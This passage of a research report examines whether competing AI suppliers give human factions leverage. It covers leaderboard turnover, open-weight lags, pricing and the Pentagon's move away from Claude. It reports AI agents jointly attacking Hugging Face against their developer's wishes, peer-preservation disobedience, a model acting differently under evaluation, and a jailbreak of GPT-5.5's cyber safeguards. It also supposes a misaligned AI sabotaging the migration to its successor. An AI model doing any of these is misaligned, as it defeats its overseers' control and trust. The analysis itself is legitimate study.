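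This is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes. Nobody had set up the message board as an experiment, and the victim was a real company. The incident also weakens the argument that hundreds of agents would be too many to coordinate.

The incident is much weaker evidence about rivals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that two OpenAI models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that drove most of the activity. The agents faced the same obstacle, and one could succeed without another failing, so they could share what they had found without first agreeing how to divide a prize. They were closer to copies with a common goal than to X and Y, which start out on opposite sides.

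About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. They may have objected to it, but they may also have run out of time or had nothing useful to add. An agent that only stays out of an attack offers less protection than one that reports it.

### Opposed human sides

No published study appears to have tested the most relevant case, in which AIs from different developers serve opposing human sides and can gain something real by betraying them. The secret-tool games involved AIs from different companies, but the losers were other AI players. The peer-preservation models disobeyed human instructions, but no rival faction stood to gain. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did real harm, but they all came from one company.

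A closer test would have two teams of people compete for money, each with an AI from a different developer. The AIs could message each other privately, and either could report the other to the humans. Researchers could vary the reward for reporting and how often the humans kept their promises, to see whether the AIs became more loyal. If the AIs' choices barely changed, the calculations about what would win X over would be a poor guide to current models, which might be responding more to an offer's wording than to its value.

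Researchers would have to disguise the test, since Sonnet 5 behaved differently when an evaluator was merely mentioned. The AIs would also need something to lose. The human teams could play for real money, but it is unclear what researchers could offer that a current model would value enough to bargain over.

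## How long AI developers keep a capability lead

A faction can play one AI supplier off against another only if both sell comparable systems. Test results and published prices show how often one developer has been clearly ahead and how soon the others caught up.

### Turnover at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests into one score, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even when the older tests are too easy for the newer models.

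OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead after GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

A company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models, because the model that overtakes its best one is often its own. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released four models that each outscored the best models from Anthropic and Google then listed in Epoch AI's table. The last of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 5 points higher than Anthropic's best released model. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points is about four months of progress.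 But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 less than seven weeks later, and it scored 161.0 against GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. Each score is uncertain by several points, so neither model was clearly better.

By November 2026, which model led depended on the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of tests, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It needed its most expensive setting to reach that score. One setting lower, the top models all tied at 62, the blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

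Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena ranking with 1,527 points in the week of 16–22 November. Arena ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 24-point gap means users would prefer Carbon to Fable 5.2 only about 53 percent of the time.

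### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models can weaken a leading AI's leverage because anyone with enough chips can download and run them. No supplier can withdraw one in an emergency or raise its price. If such a model is nearly as good as the leading AI, a faction that refuses the leading AI's terms loses only the difference in capability.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points. The leaders would normally take about seven months to gain that much, so they had presumably been improving faster than usual. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

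Chinese developers trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The best later estimate of the gap is about six months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had in November 2025.

The Chinese company DeepSeek said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders. The gap looks larger on Epoch's index, where the strongest version of V4 ranks just below GPT-5, which was already more than eight months old. A Chinese model can still be close to the leaders in one skill. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max entered Arena's November ranking for web design in ninth place, 13 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a gap within the margin of error.

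### A monopoly that lasted weeks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, and in the institute's May results it also finished 3 of 10.

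Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally good, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. Either way, Anthropic's publicly known monopoly on this ability lasted only a few weeks.

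Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 but trained it to refuse dangerous cyber requests from anyone outside a vetted group. The institute's experts found a way around those safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

A second capable model didn't give every faction a second supplier. If Anthropic worked with faction A and OpenAI refused to vet faction B, B would be as badly off as if Anthropic's Mythos were the only such model. B would have to break OpenAI's safeguards or wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

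The index can also overstate a developer's lead when a rival has a stronger model it hasn't released. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's best released model by 5 points, but Anthropic was already holding back a stronger model, Mythos.

### Falling prices

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. At that rate, the price of a new car would fall from $50,000 to $296 in two years, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used different prices and tests and found a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year.

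Falling prices alone don't prove that suppliers are undercutting each other, because prices can also fall when AI becomes cheaper to run. A monopolist selling to millions of ordinary customers might then cut its price to attract more of them, although in the worked example a lone AI would charge each faction 40 however low its costs were.

The timing of the fall is more informative about competition. The cost of a new level of performance drops by about 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by 32 percent a quarter after two years. At the first rate, a job that costs $100 at launch costs about $12 six months later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports one explanation from Epoch's study, that a new ability commands a premium while it is scarce and loses it as rivals and better engineering arrive. This pattern fits a temporary monopoly,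 but it could also occur without any rivals if the easiest engineering savings come first.

Developers respond to each other's prices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. On 9 November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (short chunks of text) read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, also down from $10 and $50.

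Identical prices are consistent with either competition or collusion, as the armour makers' matching bids were. Google's prices make a common price less likely. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until the end of November, rising to $4 and $20 in December. List prices are only a rough guide because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job.

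The US government got even better offers in August 2025, when OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 per agency. Anthropic matched the price within a week, and Google then asked for 47 cents. These prices can't have covered the companies' costs, so they presumably expected to gain something later, such as customers who would find it hard to leave. The offers show that developers were competing hard for the government's business, but they are poor evidence of what the government will pay once its staff depend on one system.

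### Leads that the averages hide

A faction may need one skill much more than the others, and AIs with similar overall scores can still differ in that skill. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were only 2.4 points apart on Epoch's index, but on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 about 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

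The gaps were just as uneven in November. The table uses scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, most of which come from Anthropic's own announcement.

| Test | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business tasks | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
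| Controlling a simulated robot | 64.9% | 29.8% | not given |

Anthropic's previous model had scored only 27.6 percent on the robot test, so a single release can create a large lead in one skill. Anthropic still had no monopoly on that skill, because some systems built specially for robots did as well or better.

### Models that few people can use

Rankings are also less informative when developers restrict their strongest models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not made it public. Only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use its successor, Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI likewise limits it to approved security customers.

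Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve customers one by one during a preview period. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing system in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. If one government decides who may buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a faction that the government opposes gains nothing from competition between them, and its best alternative may be a Chinese model about six months behind.

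### Shared chips and clouds

Rival developers also depend on some of the same suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from a few cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's comes mainly from Google and Amazon, although Google's models compete with Anthropic's. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone has about a quarter.

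Google therefore has less to gain from taking Anthropic's customers, like the arms maker that collected a royalty on its rival's submarines. A cloud company could also weaken two apparently independent AIs at once by cutting off their access to chips. But a developer that loses one cloud company may be able to switch to another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was already in use, so a developer might have to pay a lot to get it quickly.

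### When seven weeks is a long time

Short leads protect a faction only if it can wait for the next model. If the lead keeps changing about once every seven weeks, it will change about seven times during a year-long contest. The chance of a change during a three-day contest starting at a random time would be only about 6 percent, so one model would almost always lead throughout. This matters most when the factions are evenly matched.

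Factions need time to adopt a new model. If the lead changes hands about every seven weeks, and retraining staff and testing the model takes three, a faction that always buys the leading model will have it ready for only about four weeks in seven. A brief lead is therefore worth most to a faction that can switch at once or already uses that developer's systems.

### Whether the gaps will widen

Forethought argued, in writing about the concentration of power, that AI that speeds up AI research could make leads larger. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of another and both gain 14 points a year, so the gap is about 2.3 points. If AI then doubles the pace of research for both, the follower is still two months behind, but the gap grows to about 4.7 points. If only the leader has AI good enough to speed up its research, the lag in months grows as well.

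Rising training costs could also help leading developers stay ahead. The cost of training the most advanced models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so they may struggle to keep up.

The scores don't yet show the leaders' advantage growing. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was about 8 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was about 8 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, and each scored more than 6 points higher than its December counterpart.

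Among American developers, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but it has been catching up. Its spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Its models still reached the top of some rankings despite the gap.

These comparisons cover only released models. If AI-led research opens a large gap, it may appear first between models that companies use only internally, and public rankings would not show it.

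## The Pentagon's move from one AI supplier to several

Several developers sell AI of similar ability, but that helps a buyer only if the buyer can replace the system it already uses. In 2026 the Pentagon had to quickly replace Claude, the Anthropic AI that handled much of its classified work. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Pentagon reached agreements with seven other companies within nine weeks, but took seven months to stop using Claude.

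### Four contracts but one classified AI

By July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it still relied on Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. Claude was also part of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, run by the software company Palantir.

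A new supplier could not quickly match Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

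Unclassified work had a single main supplier too. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a site where its staff can use commercial AI. At launch it offered only Google's Gemini, but officials said that Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow.

### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

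The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own veto. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. On 24 February he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable and that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns.

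Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, pointed out that the second threat treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The two threats are easier to reconcile as bargaining tactics, because the Pentagon needed Claude at that moment but could replace it eventually.

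Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and made the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon kept negotiating after that, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

### Seven months to replace Claude

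On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put the products of seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It said this would avoid "vendor lock", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

The products took longer to come into use. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok joined the same day. Both had clearance for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

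| Step | Weeks after the order of 27 February |
|---|---|
| Agreements with seven companies | 9 |
| Original deadline for removing Claude | 26 |
| ChatGPT and Grok reach GenAI.mil | 26 |
| Michael says 90 percent of classified work has moved | 28 |
| Pentagon says it no longer uses Anthropic's products | 31 |

The last of these statements came on 5 October, in reply to a question from the BBC. People familiar with the matter had told the BBC that a week earlier the Pentagon was still using Claude for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. The report, carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also says that Claude was difficult to remove from Maven. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved months before. Both accounts could be true if the remaining work was outside Maven,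 but Michael had a reason to present the move as easy.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". But seven months was probably quick, because several of the replacement companies already worked with the Pentagon. A supplier without a clearance might have spent longer than that on vetting alone. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, Michael ordered a study in October of how commercial AI companies get onto classified networks, including whether one security approval could serve several parts of the military.

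The dispute was about limits on use, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Anthropic could have made the change harder or used the war to demand a higher price. It may have chosen not to partly to protect its reputation with its many other customers.

### Whether the replacements were as good

In May, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. A former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI's tools. These people knew Claude best, so some of their preference may have come from familiarity.

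Michael said in September that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, but the models had changed since February, so a replacement that was worse in the spring could have been better by the autumn.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the missing features of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude might have been just as frustrating on the same site, so the comparison is weak evidence that the replacements are worse.

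None of these accounts is a controlled comparison, in which the same staff would do the same tasks with each model. At most, they show that the replacements were good enough for the Pentagon to keep working during a war, with some drawbacks that nobody has measured.

The Pentagon also remained interested in Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos. In May, Michael called it a "separate national security moment". In August, Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the model. Even a buyer that has banned a supplier may make an exception for a product it cannot easily get elsewhere.

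### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth's argument depended on other vendors accepting terms that Anthropic would not. In February xAI agreed to allow any lawful use of its AI on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract also banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

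In July OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts barred mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits look very similar to Anthropic's. But the contract language OpenAI published in February banned independent control of autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. Anthropic wanted a limit that did not depend on the Pentagon's rules.

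The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the limits than to who would define them. It may also have trusted OpenAI more, or needed OpenAI's help more after breaking with Anthropic. In a November CNBC interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained more broadly that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But the California court's account of the negotiations mentions only the two disputed limits.

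Just before the February deadline, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. The letter argued that the Pentagon was trying to play the developers off against each other, and that this strategy worked only while each company feared that the others would give in.

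The letter's signatories were openly attempting the kind of common front that colluding suppliers need, but over safety limits rather than prices. It had the usual weakness that the signatories could not commit their companies, and each company stood to win the work that Anthropic lost. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within days, and Google reached one for classified work in late April. A few dozen employees of the two companies later supported Anthropic in court as individuals. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to ask for limits, but the Pentagon still had a supplier.

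The Pentagon has since extended its standard terms to every company that sells it a language model. An October memo requires the department to get enough information from each seller to judge whether the model meets the administration's rules on political neutrality, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A buyer with several suppliers can more easily insist on such terms, because a company that objects knows its competitors may accept them.

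### Why buyers pay for a second supplier

Deliberately buying from several suppliers usually costs more at first. Economists call this second sourcing when there are two suppliers. Suppose the main supplier would do all the work for 100 and a second would charge 20 percent more. Giving the second a quarter of the work raises the bill to 105. The buyer recovers the extra 5 if the fear of losing more work makes the main supplier cut its price by about 7 percent. The buyer also gains a working replacement for emergencies.

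The US Air Force added a second supplier of fighter engines in the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney had been the only engine supplier for the F-15 and F-16, and the Air Force was unhappy with the engines' reliability. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in February 1984 it divided an order for 160 engines, giving General Electric 120 and Pratt & Whitney 40. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, cited an estimate that the competition had cut lifetime costs by about 21 percent. Some of that saving came from reduced maintenance rather than lower prices.

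The Air Force could change each company's share of later engine orders, so a company could win more work by making a better offer. When the Navy divided its armour orders equally, companies gained little or no extra work by lowering their prices.

Splitting an order between suppliers can keep prices high even when the buyer bases the split on their bids. The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao studied auctions in which two suppliers each name one price for the whole job and another for half of it, and the buyer chooses the cheapest combination.

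Suppose either supplier can do the whole job at a cost of 10, or half of it at a cost of 4, because a full job would strain its capacity. If only one supplier could win, they would undercut each other until the price reached 10. But if the buyer allows a split, each can ask 12 for the whole job and 6 for half. The buyer pays 12 either way and splits the work, so each supplier makes a profit of 2.

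Neither supplier has a reason to undercut the other, because one that offered to do the whole job for slightly less than 12 would win it but make slightly less than 2. Each can also veto a split by asking a very high price for its half. The buyer pays 12 for work that costs 8 to do, even though the two suppliers never communicate. Anton and Yao also found conditions under which a buyer still does better by allowing splits.

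An AI developer short of chips could have costs like these. The Pentagon may be less exposed to this risk on GenAI.mil, where staff can choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. If the Pentagon pays by use, a supplier can win more work by improving its model. The risk is greater for classified contracts that assign each company a fixed part of the work.

The $200 million contract ceilings do not show what any company charges, so it is unclear how much rivalry has lowered the Pentagon's prices. The cheap introductory offers made to federal agencies in 2025 are expiring. The Government Accountability Office's chief scientist expects full prices to slow agencies' use of AI over the next eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. An executive at the AI company Cognition advised agencies to sign fixed-price contracts tied to results,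 partly to avoid dependence on one vendor.

### How many AIs seven vendors supply

The seven companies from May supply fewer than seven independent AIs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI) develop well-known frontier models. Reflection is a start-up working on open-weight models. Nvidia also publishes models, but it matters mainly because it makes the chips most of the others use. Microsoft and Amazon have some models of their own but are mainly cloud companies that host other developers' AI, including OpenAI's.

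If the Pentagon can get an OpenAI model from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, the three may compete on the price of hosting it, but that does not lower what OpenAI charges for the model. A second host would help if the first host's data centre failed, but not if the model itself refused an order.

The vendors also have financial ties to one another, and one of them has ties to Anthropic, the company they replaced. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 on computing power from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceX competes with Anthropic for government work but would lose a very large customer if Anthropic failed. Either company can cancel the agreements with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

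The Pentagon was becoming less dependent on Anthropic but probably more dependent on AI. The number of people using GenAI.mil grew during the dispute, from 1.3 million in May to almost 1.7 million by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon could replace Claude inside Maven, but it kept Maven, so whichever model it uses, it now depends partly on Palantir, the company that connects the models to its data.

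### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it, and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose such broad penalties.

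By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after delivering it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the war. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, saying Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerned sabotage by an adversary, but the law in this case covered risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority decided that the Pentagon did not have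 to show hostile intent, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The California ruling describes what appears to be the same refusal to answer researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

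If a model's unpredictability is enough to make its developer a risk, the developers of its replacements could be risks too. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Using several models offers some protection against this risk, provided they don't all refuse the same order.

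On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers would stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed similar decisions before. The case was still open at the start of December.

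Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. But it could afford to refuse. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November. A supplier that sold only to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Who was bargaining

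The dispute was between two human organisations. Anthropic decided which limits to keep, and Claude had no part in the negotiations. The limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and its monitoring system could not stop the model from carrying out a task.

Amodei offered to help with the move, but a misaligned AI bargaining for itself would have no reason to do the same, and it might help badly on purpose. It could have many chances to do so in a seven-month migration, since staff might use the old AI to rewrite software for its successor or to test the successor's work. A faction that expected this would need people or other AIs that could manage the change without the old AI.

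The Pentagon also had no rival competing for Claude's help. In the worked example, half of what a faction would give up for exclusive help came from the fear that the AI would otherwise work for its enemy. Anthropic's refusal did not make Claude available to Iran. If it had, the Pentagon would have spent seven months fighting an enemy that was using the AI its own staff considered the best available.
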